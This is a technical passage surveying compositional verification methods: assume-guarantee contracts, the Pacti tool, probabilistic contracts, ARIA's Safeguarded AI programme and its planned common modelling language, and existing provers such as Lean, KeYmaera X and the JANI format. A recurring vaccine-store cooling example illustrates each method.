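Joining systems adds their functions and their slacks. The composition rule still applies, but showing that the joined system is stable also requires checking that the total slack is small enough.

This check catches the unstable pair. Replace the coefficient 2 by c and let φ(x) = x². Then

dφ/dt = −2x² + 2cxy ≤ −x² + c²y²,

so the first system has a certificate with α(y) = c²y² and no slack. The other system has the same certificate with x and y exchanged. The joined system has no outside input, so the wiring needs κ(x² + y²) ≥ c²(x² + y²), and the smallest slack that works is κ(r) = c²r. What remains is (1 − c²)r, which increases only if c is less than 1. At c = 2 the check fails. At c = ½ it succeeds and shows that x² + y² shrinks at least as fast as e^(−0.75t). For this example the check gives the exact answer, because x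 + y grows or shrinks at the rate c − 1.

Without the loop, even a coefficient of 2 is not a problem. If x affects y but y does not affect x, the engineer can use 8x² as the first Lyapunov function. The second system's assumption, 4x², is half of that, so a slack of r/2 is enough. In the loop, rescaling one function to help one connection makes the other connection worse.

All of this is theory so far. Capucci and Myers leave practical implementations to future work. They also plan to extend the rules from safe states to more general properties of whole trajectories.

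### Computing contracts with Pacti

Existing tools work from contracts that engineers have already written. AGREE checks architecture models level by level against their components' contracts, and OCRA checks whether the contracts of the parts refine the contract of the whole. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) introduces an open-source tool that computes the contracts of composed systems and of missing parts.

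The composition formula alone gives long expressions that contain the system's internal variables. Pacti returns a contract that uses only the system's inputs and outputs. To do this, it may weaken the exact result, which is safe because a system that satisfies a contract also satisfies any weaker one. For a quotient, it may strengthen the result, since a part that meets a stricter contract than necessary still meets the required one.

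Pacti's original version handles linear inequalities, which are enough for the inference about heat that was not possible in Modelica. Suppose a power cut lasts c hours and lets in h kilojoules. The wall guarantees h ≤ 200c. The air in the store starts at 5 °C and, assuming h ≤ 300, guarantees a final temperature T ≤ 5 + h/100. Pacti uses the wall's guarantee to rewrite the air's assumption as 200c ≤ 300, or c ≤ 1.5. It then eliminates h from the guarantees, which leaves T ≤ 5 + 2c. The resulting contract for the whole store bounds the final temperature using only the length of the cut.

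Pacti avoids circular reasoning by rejecting a composition with an error if the two components feed each other and the assumptions of both depend on those inputs.

One case study applies the quotient to a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians at a crossing. The car's contract sets minimum probabilities of safe behavior, and the controller's contract gives lower bounds on these probabilities in terms of how often the vision system recognizes what is there. Dividing the car's contract by the controller's gives a contract for the vision system. At distance d, between 1 and 10, the vision system must recognize a pedestrian with probability at least 1.02 − 0.063d or 0.6, whichever is greater. The required probability falls from about 96% at distance 1 to 60% at about 6.7, and stays at 60% beyond that. Incer and colleagues fitted the controller's bounds to probabilities calculated at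 sampled detection rates, so the result depends on how well those samples represent other rates.

*Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) applies Pacti to early spacecraft and aircraft design. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses Pacti's composition operation to look for faulty components. This works because if a system breaks its composed guarantee even though its assumption held, at least one component must have broken its own contract.

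Linear inequalities can't express "always" or "again and again". *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends Pacti with a restricted temporal logic that can express both. The paper tests it on a simplified emergency-braking system with a supervisor that chooses a speed and a vehicle that follows it. The composed contract contained a condition that was in neither component's contract: the road may count as clear only if the nearest obstacle is at least 20 metres away. Between 15 and 20 metres, the supervisor could command a speed below 2 m/s in its "moving" mode, which the vehicle's contract doesn't allow. It took a median of 0.93 seconds to compute both the contract for the system, including a third component that predicts the remaining distance, and the contract for a missing supervisor.

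Larger problems can take much longer. In one family of tests, eliminating two true-or-false variables took 0.06 seconds, six took 27 seconds, and eight took more than ten minutes. Eliminating up to eight real-valued variables took less than a second. The answers can also be stricter or looser than necessary. In random tests with non-trivial answers, Narter and colleagues found the exact result in 35% of cases when strengthening a condition and 79% when weakening one. They found no unsound results.

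### Finding the assumptions

In these examples, someone had to write each part's contract. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020), in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, argue that finding contracts is much harder than using them, especially when the parts depend on each other in a circle. They study linear systems that affect one another from one time step to the next, which provides the delay that circular reasoning requires.

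For the two stores with a shared wall, their approach replaces the assumed limit of 8 °C for both with variable limits b and b′. The first store can keep its limit if 0.9b + 0.05b′ − 0.25 ≤ b, or b′ ≤ 2b + 5, and the second needs b ≤ 2b′ + 5. The pairs of limits that satisfy both conditions form a convex region, so an optimizer can search it efficiently. For example, a limit of 8 °C for one store is compatible with 20 °C for the other but not with 22 °C. Ghasemi and colleagues also define a measure of how far a set of contracts is from being compatible. Each subsystem solves a small optimization problem, and the combined results show how to adjust the contracts.

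Software protocols need a different kind of search. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) describes a search for a separate inductive invariant for each component. An inductive invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves, like the certificates for Moore machines. In one example, a manager tells several databases whether to commit or abort a transaction, and all the databases must make the same decision. They can guarantee this if they assume that the manager never orders a commit before all of them are prepared, and never orders both a commit and an abort. The manager's contract must guarantee both conditions.

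Dardik and Kang write these contracts in terms of actions that components share, such as "commit". The contracts can therefore relate what has happened in one component to what has happened in another, which separate conditions on the room and the thermostat could not do. Once every component has an invariant that proves its contract, the conjunction of these invariants is an invariant of the whole system. Dardik and Kang applied the method to an industrial protocol used by the database company MongoDB, which they say existing automatic methods cannot handle. Their method needed some human help on this protocol, so discovering contracts is not yet fully automatic at that scale.

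### Promises with probabilities

No real supplier can promise with certainty that cuts will always be short, so suppose it promises P with probability at least 0.99 over a year. The store's contract guarantees that it stays at or below 8 °C with probability at least 0.98 whenever P is certain and the weather is mild. Together, the two contracts guarantee this temperature in mild weather with a probability of at least 0.97, because the two kinds of failure might never coincide, and their probabilities of up to 0.01 and 0.02 would then add up.

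Such promises don't fit the set algebra directly. A single history can show that a store exceeded 8 °C, but not that it does so too often. The guarantee is a condition on probability distributions over histories, and contracts that limit each part's failures separately leave out how those failures are related. If two stores' contracts each limit the probability of a breach in the next cut to at most 0.118, the probability that both breach can be anything from 0 to 0.118. The Markov category diagrams gave three different values in this range, depending on how the stores were connected to the grid, so the contracts would have to mention the grid to determine which value applies.

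In 2010, Marta Kwiatkowska and colleagues proposed rules for contracts of the form "if the assumption holds with probability at least p, the guarantee holds with probability at least q". The systems these contracts describe combine random steps with choices that have no assigned probabilities. To verify a contract, a model checker must show that no way of making those choices satisfies the assumption while breaking the guarantee.

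Learning such assumptions automatically is harder for probabilistic systems than for non-random ones. When a non-random system fails a check, a tool can use a single run as a counterexample to improve its guess. In *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples*, Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke (2012) instead learn from trees of possible runs with probabilities on their branches. They compare systems by simulation, a relation in which one system can match every step of another, including the probabilities. A failed comparison always yields a tree as a counterexample, and nothing simpler is enough in general. They prove that no algorithm can learn an unknown system from arbitrary trees of this kind. Learning becomes possible if each tree follows an actual execution of the system under test, as the trees from their own checking algorithm do. They use this method to generate assumptions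 for verifying a system in parts.

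## The Safeguarded AI programme's search for a common language

Each approach so far lacks something needed to prove the vaccine store safe. Modelica has no notation for a range of outside temperatures, the complete laws for string diagrams cover only finite sets of values, and DOTS joins only systems of one kind at a time. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is based on the view that no existing modelling language covers the systems that matter for safety, so one new language should host all the others.

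David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, notes in his 2024 thesis that a lockdown changes the demand for electricity and that vaccine research changes the course of an epidemic. Modelling such effects requires joining parts that specialists write in different notations. Choosing one notation for everything would exclude some of the parts. Nora Ammann, the current director, argues in her 2026 thesis that this choice would limit from the outset what the programme could be used for.

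Dalrymple therefore asks for a "meta-ontology". An ontology lists the kinds of things in the world, such as stores, walls and power cuts, and how they can relate. A meta-ontology is a framework in which people can write many such lists. Differential equations are one example, and the Semantic Web, a standard way of describing data on the internet, is another. Dalrymple argues that the world is too complex for anyone to build its contents into a language in advance.

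### From the Open Agency Architecture to the second thesis

Dalrymple published an early version of the plan, the Open Agency Architecture, on the AI Alignment Forum in December 2022. People and AI systems would first build a formal world model together and agree on which outcomes were unacceptable. They would then train an AI system to act in that model and verify its behaviour there before deploying it. The plan called for an infra-Bayesian world model, a type developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel that uses sets of probability distributions where a Bayesian model uses a single distribution.

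ARIA published the first version of Dalrymple's thesis in February 2024 and a call for theory projects on 11 April. The call's most ambitious goal was a single composite model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. A network of AI systems would use this model to judge whether other AI systems' actions were safe. ARIA started with theory because most of the programme depended on whether a common language for world models was possible.

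The argument had shifted by the time Ammann wrote the second thesis in May 2026. AI agents were producing software faster than people could check it, and she expected them to become the heaviest users of the new language. The technical requirements hardly changed, though one became slightly looser. Dalrymple wanted a single mathematical construction, a monad, to cover both chance and ignorance, while Ammann asked for a framework that can represent both.

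### What the language must do

The first requirement is a syntax that supports version control, so that several people or AI agents can change a model at the same time. Suppose one engineer gives the vaccine store a smaller cooling unit, which removes 2.5 degrees per hour instead of 3, and another moves the store to a site where the outside air is 35 °C. While the power is on, the store can stay below 8 °C with either change alone, but it settles at 10 °C with both. A program that merges text files would accept the two edits because they affect different lines. Ammann wants merging to work on the structure of the model and to report which constraint the combined edits violate.

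The language also needs a formal semantics for systems with infinitely many states. Dalrymple wants to assume only that the state space is σ-compact, meaning it is a union of countably many compact spaces. A space is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of those sets are enough. Compactness often makes it possible to prove something about the whole space by dividing it into finitely many pieces and checking each one. The interval of temperatures from −5 to 25 °C is compact, for example. The whole real line isn't, but it is σ-compact because it is the union of the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2, and so on.

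The condition also allows some infinite-dimensional spaces. One example is the space of one-day temperature curves with a bounded rate of change, where the distance between two curves is their largest gap. For each whole number n, the curves that stay within n degrees of zero and never change faster than n degrees per hour form a compact space, and these compact spaces together make up the whole space. If the store starts between −5 and 25 °C and the outside air is at 25 °C, its temperature never changes faster than 3 degrees per hour, so all of its curves belong to just one of these compact spaces. The space of all continuous curves, with no bound on their rate of change, is not σ-compact.

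Dalrymple defines dynamics broadly, as any rule for deducing information about some observable quantities from information about others. The heat equation is such a rule, and it works in both directions. The manager can use it to calculate the temperature after a two-hour power cut, or to infer from a peak of 8.6 °C that the power was off for about two hours. In the theory call, ARIA lists the kinds of model that the language should be able to express, including partial differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets, games with many players and hybrid systems. It also lists large language models, as probabilistic programs that keep producing output.

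ARIA also wants to state and prove relationships between models. Rounding the store's temperature to whole degrees was not an exact simplification, because a rounded 8 can lead to 8 or 9. A model that allows both outcomes is still a sound abstraction, since it includes everything the real store can do. A safety proof for the model therefore also covers the store. A third relationship is approximation, in which the behaviours of two models differ by at most a known amount.

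As a starting point for representing uncertainty, ARIA suggests credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions. If the manager doesn't know whether the grid is good or poor and has no probabilities for either, the chance that the next cut causes a breach can be anything from 0.039 to 0.197. A proof has to hold for every value in this range. ARIA adds partiality, the possibility that a process never returns a result, as when a sensor stops responding. Dalrymple's monad would specify how these kinds of uncertainty combine from one step to the next. At a workshop in December 2023, participants noted that the known candidates for this monad can give different results when two unrelated steps are swapped.

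A specification may have to compare what an AI system did with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an AI controller saves electricity by letting the store warm to 7 °C, and an hour-long power cut then raises it to 8.7 °C. If the AI had done nothing, the store would have been at 5 °C before the cut and reached only 6.9 °C. Dalrymple would count this as harm by the controller and limit the probability of such harm. A breach during a three-hour power cut would not count if it would have happened anyway.

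The controller may be a neural network, and ARIA wants the language to represent networks with 100 million parameters without treating them as black boxes. Many such networks are piecewise linear. A very small one might set the cooling power, as a fraction of its maximum, to 0 below 4 °C, T − 4 between 4 and 5 °C, and 1 above 5 °C. At 5 °C or above, the store cools by at least 3 − 2 = 1 degree per hour, so it can't rise past 5 °C while the power is on. This proof needs only one of the three pieces, but a large network can have far too many pieces to check one at a time, and Ammann wants the language to expose the network's internal structure so that algorithms can exploit it.

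Finally, the language must accept many kinds of certificate, so that an AI system can use whichever argument works. One kind is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. If it is never negative and is at least 1 whenever a breach occurs, its starting value is an upper bound on the probability of a breach. The bound (59/60)^(97 − n) that Caesar checked for the store is an example. Other kinds include proofs that split a problem into cases and bound each one, and the output of automated solvers.

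### The comparison with Codd and SQL

There is a precedent in databases for the hopes both theses express for the language. In 1970, IBM researcher Edgar Codd proposed storing data as relations, which users see as tables. A small set of operations takes tables as input and returns tables, so users can combine the operations freely. SQL, the query language that grew out of this work, lets someone ask which stores exceeded 8 °C last week without specifying how to find the answer. ARIA said in the theory call that, in the best case, its approach could have a similar impact on uncertain knowledge.

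The comparison works well for storage. A database can already reject a temperature reading above 8 °C if its owner sets that constraint. Under Ammann's design, checking a proof would be the same operation as checking a constraint, so the database could reject a change to the store's model unless it came with a proof that the temperature stays below 8 °C in every state the model can reach.

The comparison is weaker for the language itself. Codd could start from one simple structure, the table, but ARIA has to reconcile many structures that join in different ways. A basic relational query on a finite database always finishes, but Ackerman, Freer and Roy proved that no algorithm can carry out every conditioning step in a probabilistic language, and many questions about hybrid systems are undecidable. A common language could still store such models, but it couldn't guarantee an answer to every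 query about them.

The timescales also differ. SQL became a US standard in 1986, sixteen years after Codd's paper. Safeguarded AI began in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

### The 22 theory projects

ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards for theory, with up to £3.5 million for the first year, and funded 22 projects. It did not expect any team to solve the whole problem. Each was to take on a part that seemed critical, and ARIA hoped that a single solution would emerge from the results. Going by the aims in ARIA's list of theory teams, the projects divide roughly as follows:

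| Part of the problem | Project leads |
|---|---|
| Chance and ignorance | Ohad Kammar; Fabio Zanasi; Sam Staton; Vanessa Kosoy |
| Joining systems and changing modes | David Jaz Myers; Amar Hadzihasanovic; Nobuko Yoshida |
| Specifications and logic | Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey; Matteo Capucci; Alex Kavvos; Pawel Sobocinski; Alexandra Silva |
| Certificates and verification | Alessandro Abate; Mirco Giacobbe; Radu Calinescu; Stefano Gogioso; Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard |
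| Approximation and simplification | Filippo Bonchi; Fernando Rosas |
| General foundations | Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs; Nicola Gambino; David Corfield |

Some of these aims closely match problems from earlier sections. Hadzihasanovic's team is extending Petri nets to systems whose set of possible events changes when they switch mode. Giacobbe's team wants supermartingale certificates for properties that unfold over time, such as "the store always returns to 5 °C after a cut". Rosas is studying how much detail can be removed from a model before it stops being accurate.

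ARIA allowed teams to change direction if their original question turned out to be wrong or too hard. Kavvos's project began as a study of two-dimensional Kripke semantics, a way of interpreting logics about changing states. In June 2026, ARIA listed it as "Event Structures as World Models".

Earlier sections described results from several of these teams: Kammar's on quasi-Borel spaces, Bonchi's on tape diagrams, Myers's on joining systems and Capucci's on combining certificates. These results are substantial, but they use different foundations. Kammar's team planned to connect some of them by translating other teams' formalisms into quasi-Borel spaces, or vice versa, which would have been a step towards a common language.

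### The missing definition

In 2024 ARIA planned to combine the theory into a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation. One lead author would direct the work between September 2025 and September 2026. ARIA estimated the budget for this second phase at £1.9 million.

The planned period has ended, and ARIA has not announced a finished definition or a public draft on its programme pages. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* still described the definition as the "intended output". By then at least seven of the theory projects had closed, including Kammar's, Zanasi's and Kosoy's, and at least eleven were still active. A project may have closed simply because its contract ended. Even so, of the four teams working most directly on chance and ignorance, only Staton's was still active.

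The software depends partly on this definition. In a February 2025 funding call, ARIA offered £14.2 million for three to six teams to build the infrastructure and user interfaces. The infrastructure teams would first work out detailed requirements with the theorists, and after twelve months ARIA would decide whether each team should continue. Work was due to start in June 2025, so the decision was due around June 2026. According to ARIA's programme page, teams are building and testing the toolkit, but it lists no release. CatColab, which is on Ammann's reading list, is already public but covers only a small share of the requirements.

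| Requirement | What exists | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One definition of the languages | A plan from April 2024 | Only stated; no draft announced by September 2026 |
| Syntax with version control | Design goals from May 2026; Staton's project also covers the theory | In progress |
| Rules for joining systems | The double operadic theory (2025) | Delivered on paper for one kind of system at a time |
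| State spaces beyond the finite | Quasi-Borel results on random functions and conditioning (2017 and 2026) | Delivered on paper for probability |
| Several kinds of dynamics in one model | Active projects on hybrid systems and Petri nets | In progress in September 2026 |
| Chance and ignorance together | Partial results from several teams | In progress in September 2026 |
| Specifications, including comparisons with doing nothing | Active projects on logics for systems | In progress; no common specification language announced |
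| Neural controllers | A requirement in both theses; Gogioso's project on analysing networks has closed | Only stated for the common language |
| Certificates | Rules for combining them (April 2026); Giacobbe's project on new kinds is active | Partly delivered on paper, with software still to come |

The theoretical results are valuable even if the common language never appears, because other tools can use them. But they don't yet let an engineer write a single model of the vaccine store that includes its heat equation, thermostat, uncertain grid and neural controller, and check a proof about it.

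### The 2025 and 2026 changes of direction

ARIA planned to spend £18 million on a machine-learning team that would train AI systems to write models and find proofs in the new language. It cancelled this part of the programme in 2025, shortly before the deadline for full proposals, and moved the money to tooling. Dalrymple explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, so he thought general-purpose AI systems would soon learn the necessary skills anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would reject every proposal.

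The decision gives the programme one less task but makes the language more important. A specialised AI system could have been trained on an unfamiliar notation, but a general-purpose one will have been trained on far more Python, and existing theorem provers, than any language that ARIA has yet to release. Dalrymple responds that AI companies want difficult new tasks for training, which ARIA can supply by publishing its tools and examples. A proof checker is especially useful for training because it accepts a program only if the proof covers every case, which makes it harder to cheat than a set of tests.

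ARIA next turned the applications part of the programme towards cybersecurity. Dalrymple had already suggested a formally verified firewall as the first demonstration, partly because results come faster in information technology than in physical industries. He also noted that power grids and water systems increasingly rely on internet connections that attackers can reach. ARIA had originally planned to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a safer channel than general-purpose chat, on the assumption that they might keep the riskiest systems from open release. It says it also changed direction because it concluded that this assumption was false. Ammann adds that an international agreement to use such safeguards has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

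Before the second thesis appeared, Dalrymple became the programme's technical advisor and Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, replaced him as director. ARIA said the tooling teams' contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same. It opened a call for cybersecurity projects on 20 May 2026 and has since put £22 million into eight of them. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA requires the teams to produce production-quality components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties.

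### What this leaves for physical systems

In April 2025, physical systems were still the main application. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine UK teams would work on safety guarantees in that part of the programme. One of the physical projects, SAILS, studies pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes. ARIA is letting the existing projects finish and has considered extending a few, but it cancelled the larger second round it had planned.

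The theorists can continue to work on heat, randomness and ignorance, but the eight new projects will test little of that work. Programs run in discrete steps, and the definition of a programming language largely determines what each step does, so a team needs no differential equations or sets of probability distributions to prove that a firewall never forwards a forbidden message. The projects will seriously test version control, fast proof-checking and AI-written proofs, but mostly not the requirements for σ-compact state spaces and combined uncertainty.

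A successful cybersecurity project would therefore be weak evidence for the common language. Engineers proved the seL4 microkernel correct years before the programme began, using an existing theorem prover, and a team could verify a firewall in the same way. Stronger evidence would come from a system like the vaccine store or a regional power grid, where several kinds of model have to work together.

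Ammann still intends to move on to such systems as the tools mature. She lists energy, transport and medical devices among the later targets, along with scientific models of epidemics and the climate. For scientific models, she suggests it may be necessary to verify consistency instead of correctness. For example, a program could check that a hospital model and an epidemic model use the same number of infected people, but that number could still be wrong. She leaves open whether ARIA will hold another call for applications in 2027. If it does, the new teams will have less than a year before the programme ends.

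## The case for using existing provers and model checkers instead

A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, is a program in which people write definitions and proofs in a formal logic. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks every step. The logics of these three are general enough to define differential equations, probability distributions and programs, so a modeller could describe the whole vaccine store in one of them without waiting for a new language.

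Lean's main library, Mathlib, includes a theory of Markov kernels and theorems on when a differential equation has a unique solution. Isabelle's archive has entries on differential equations, Markov chains and quasi-Borel spaces. *HHLPy* (2022) credits Huerta y Munive and Struth with building components for verifying hybrid systems in Isabelle, and *Scalable Automated Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) belongs to the same line of work. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) does the same for contracts. Coverage of probability is less even. For example, the Rocq formalization of probabilistic programs described earlier has no unbounded loops.

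### The store in Lean

In Lean, the store during a power cut could look like this:

```
def Wall (W T Q : ℝ → ℝ) : Prop :=     -- Q: heat entering, kJ per hour
  ∀ t, Q t = 10 * (W t - T t)

def Air (T Q : ℝ → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ t, HasDerivAt T (Q t / 100) t      -- the rate of change of T is Q/100

def Store (W T : ℝ → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∃ Q, Wall W T Q ∧ Air T Q

theorem one_cut (W T : ℝ → ℝ) (store : Store W T)
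    (weather : ∀ t, W t ≤ 25) (start : T 0 ≤ 5) :
    ∀ t : ℝ, 0 ≤ t → t ≤ 1.5 → T t ≤ 8
```

The proof would follow the last line. As in the semantics for Modelica, each component is a condition on trajectories. The symbol ∧ ("and") joins two components, and ∃ ("there exists") hides the heat flow inside the store. The outside temperature W can vary in any way as long as it stays at or below 25 °C.

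AI systems are also learning to write such proofs. Two papers on Ammann's own reading list are about training AI to prove mathematical theorems formally.

### KeYmaera X

General proof assistants leave the user to find a convenient way of reasoning about each kind of system. KeYmaera X, a prover from André Platzer and colleagues, is built for hybrid systems. Its language, differential dynamic logic (dL), describes a system as a hybrid program made from these statements:

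| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := e | Give x the value of e |
| x := * | Give x any real value |
| ?Q | Continue only if Q is true |
| x′ = e & Q | Follow the differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
| α ; β | Run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α* | Repeat α any number of times |

The formula [α]P means that P is true in every state that α can reach. As *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out, one formula can mention several hybrid programs, so it can compare two designs. For a power cut of up to 1.5 hours, the claim about the store is

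T = 5 ∧ t = 0 → [T′ = 0.1(25 − T), t′ = 1 & t ≤ 1.5] T ≤ 8.

*Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) lists three rules that are enough to prove it. The differential invariant rule checks rates of change to show that a condition stays true. The differential cut rule adds a proved condition to the assumptions. The enclosure rule lets someone proving e > 0 assume e ≥ 0 along the way, provided e ≥ 0 at the start.

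1. To prove T < 25, use the enclosure rule to assume T ≤ 25.
2. The rate of change, 0.1(25 − T), is then never negative. By the differential invariant rule, T ≥ 5.
3. Add T ≥ 5 by a differential cut. The rate is now at most 2, so T ≤ 5 + 2t.
4. Since t ≤ 1.5, T is at most 8, which is less than 25. This completes the proof that T < 25.
5. Add T < 25 by a cut and repeat steps 2 and 3, this time without the temporary assumption. The result is T ≤ 8.

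The informal proof in the first section relied on the temperature only rising during a cut. That is true only while the store is colder than the outside air, which the proof assumed without showing it. The enclosure rule supplies the missing step. It is sound because the temperature can't pass 25 °C without reaching it first, and the assumption holds until then.

To allow for different weather, the modeller can put "W := * ; ?(20 ≤ W ∧ W ≤ 25)" before the equation and replace 25 with W inside it, and the same proof works.

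The remaining steps are ordinary arithmetic, which KeYmaera X can pass to a solver such as Z3. Anyone relying on the proof therefore has to trust that solver as well as the small kernel.

### Checking the work of simulators and AI systems

Engineers often prefer numerical tools that compute a band containing every possible trajectory. These tools are too complex to verify easily, so Qian and Platzer check their results instead. Their method covers tools that use Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an interval for the error.

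For the store, a tool might output the claim that the temperature stays within 0.02 degrees of 5 + 2t − 0.1t² for 1.5 hours. Checking this means substituting any curve within that band into the right-hand side of the heat equation and integrating. The result differs from the polynomial by at most 0.0143 degrees, so it is still in the band. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the true trajectory is in the band too. The temperature after 1.5 hours is therefore at most 7.795 °C, close to the exact value of 7.786 °C.

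Qian and Platzer prove that dL can derive every enclosure that passes this test with a small margin. Their method covers polynomial differential equations over a limited time. They implemented it in KeYmaera X without changing the kernel, and wrote a faster checker in Lean. In the process they found soundness bugs in two existing tools. *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) likewise reports that many of its proof techniques had unsound predecessors. A rule derived in an existing logic can't make that logic unsound, but designers of a new modelling language would risk unsoundness with every new rule.

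The main drawback of KeYmaera X has been the expert labour it requires. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, used GPT-5 for that work. GPT-5 proposed a proof script, KeYmaera X ran it, and GPT-5 summarized what had gone wrong before trying again. They tested this on five problems, including train braking, a chemical reaction and a nuclear plant's coolant system. A human expert had taken three days to complete the coolant proof.

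KeYmaera X's built-in automation solved none of the five problems. GPT-5 solved two when it received a full list of its earlier attempts, and all five when it received summaries instead. The researchers allowed eight runs and $24 of model calls per problem. The sample is small and the researchers developed the problems themselves, but the kernel checked the proofs, so the successes don't depend on trusting GPT-5.

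This result also weakens one argument against a new language. KeYmaera X's proof scripts are rare online, yet GPT-5 could write them after reading a guide. A general-purpose AI system might learn ARIA's language the same way.

### Components in KeYmaera X

dL originally had no notion of a component with an interface. Müller, Mitsch and colleagues (2018), in *Tactical Contract Composition for Hybrid System Component Verification*, added one without changing the kernel. A component has a controller, a set of differential equations and ports. When two components are joined, their controllers run one after the other, their differential equations run in parallel, and the ports then pass values between them. The order of the controllers doesn't matter because neither changes a variable that the other uses.

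The contracts can describe how a value changes between readings. Suppose the store guarantees that T − T⁻ ≤ 2(t − t⁻), where T⁻ and t⁻ are the temperature and time at the last reading. An alarm that takes a reading every quarter of an hour and sounds above 7.5 °C will always sound before the store passes 8 °C, because the temperature can rise by at most half a degree between readings. The alarm's manufacturer can prove this without the heat equation.

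Users prove each component's contract and check that every output's guarantee implies the assumption of the input it feeds. A tactic, a program that assembles proofs, then produces a proof for the whole system. If the tactic contains a mistake, the kernel rejects its proof. Müller and colleagues contrast this with an earlier proposal by Lunel and colleagues, which added rules for parallel composition that users would have to trust.

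They compared proofs by components with proofs of the same systems as single models:

| System | Time by components | Time as one model | Manual steps by components | Manual steps as one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled robot | 189 s | 1,934 s | 0 | 0 |
| European train control | 873 s | 15,306 s | 0 | 0 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 718 s | 902 s | 31 | 96 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 753 s | 568 s | 50 | 131 |

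The times include checking the connections and the composition proof. (The listed times for train control add up to 914 seconds rather than 873, but either figure makes the component proof about 17 times faster.) The cruise control proof took about a third longer when split into components. Müller and colleagues explain that the single model was already small and used variable-saving tricks that were not available in the component version.

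Each system has only two components, so these results don't show how the savings change with size. Müller and colleagues also don't establish whether people find it easier to design a system from components.

Their components exchange values only at discrete moments and share no variables that change. Two vaccine stores that share a wall exchange heat continuously, so a modeller would have to treat them as one component or approximate the exchange. Modelica can connect the two stores directly.

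### JANI: sharing files between model checkers

Another option is to keep the existing tools and agree on a file format. *JANI* (Budde, Dehnert and colleagues, 2017) proposes one for probabilistic model checkers. A JANI model is a network of automata with variables, along with the properties to check. The automata range from simple transition systems to stochastic hybrid automata, which combine differential equations, random events and choices with no assigned probabilities. A separate protocol lets one program send a model to another and receive the results.

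JANI describes connections with synchronisation vectors. If the store's automata are the mains, the cooling unit and the alarm, the vector [lost, lost, −] means that the mains and the cooling unit react to a power loss together and the alarm does not take part. Vectors also specify whether the alarm and the manager's pager must both act, which SysML's "connect" left open. A vector that names both requires both to act, unless the modeller declares that the pager always accepts the signal.

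Budde and colleagues kept the core specification to five pages because earlier standards had failed. LOTOS, for example, was an international standard with effectively one implementation. They argue that such standards are hard to implement, arrive after tools have established their own languages, and struggle to serve many purposes while staying concise. ARIA's language faces all of these problems. AI agents could reduce the first two by writing the necessary translators, but it would still be hard to keep the language concise while serving many purposes.

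JANI has done better within its field. *Momba* (Köhl, Klauck and Hermanns, 2021) describes it as "well-entrenched" among researchers in quantitative model checking. The *Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set* requires every model to be available in JANI, and CONVINCE's *Quick Start*, a guide for robot developers, describes a tool that translates robot software into the format. In tests by Budde and colleagues on four benchmark models, the model checker Storm took at most about 10% longer to build the JANI version than the version in the older Prism language.

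However, tools that share the JANI format don't all support the same kinds of model. In 2017, only one of eight analysis engines accepted stochastic hybrid automata, so most of them couldn't have analysed a store with both a heat equation and random power cuts. JANI also has no format for certificates, so users have to trust the converter and the model checker, although they can compare the answers of several tools on the same file.

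### What embedding loses

Ammann objects that a single existing notation would limit the programme's scope. This objection applies to JANI, and to dL, whose hybrid programs have no probabilities. It is weaker against a general proof assistant, in which users can define all of these notations. The objection to a proof assistant has to be that writing everything in one logic loses structure that other software needs.

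The Lean store is a good test. Here is a second definition of it:

```
def Store' (W T : ℝ → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ t, HasDerivAt T (0.1 * (W t - T t)) t
```

The second version permits exactly the same trajectories as the first, but it no longer mentions the wall. Lean treats equivalent propositions as equal, so no function defined in its logic can take the store's proposition and return a list of its parts. A program outside the logic can read the source text, but nothing requires a modeller to write the version that includes the wall. In a wiring diagram, the wall and its connections are part of the model, so a tool can find everything that exchanges heat with the store by following the wires.

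Efficient analysis often depends on such structure. Budde and colleagues point out that files listing every state of a model grow with the number of states and lose the structure that symbolic model checkers use. KeYmaera X's composition tactic also needs structure, because it has to identify which variables each component's program reads and writes.

But a proof assistant can keep the structure. A modeller can define diagrams as a data type in Lean, with a function that assigns each diagram its set of trajectories. Software can then search and rearrange the diagrams, and the kernel can check proofs of theorems about all of them by induction on the syntax. This is called a deep embedding, whereas the listings above are shallow ones. It avoids the need for a new logic and a new kernel, but someone must still design the diagrams, the rules for connecting them and their semantics, which is much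 of the work ARIA is paying for.

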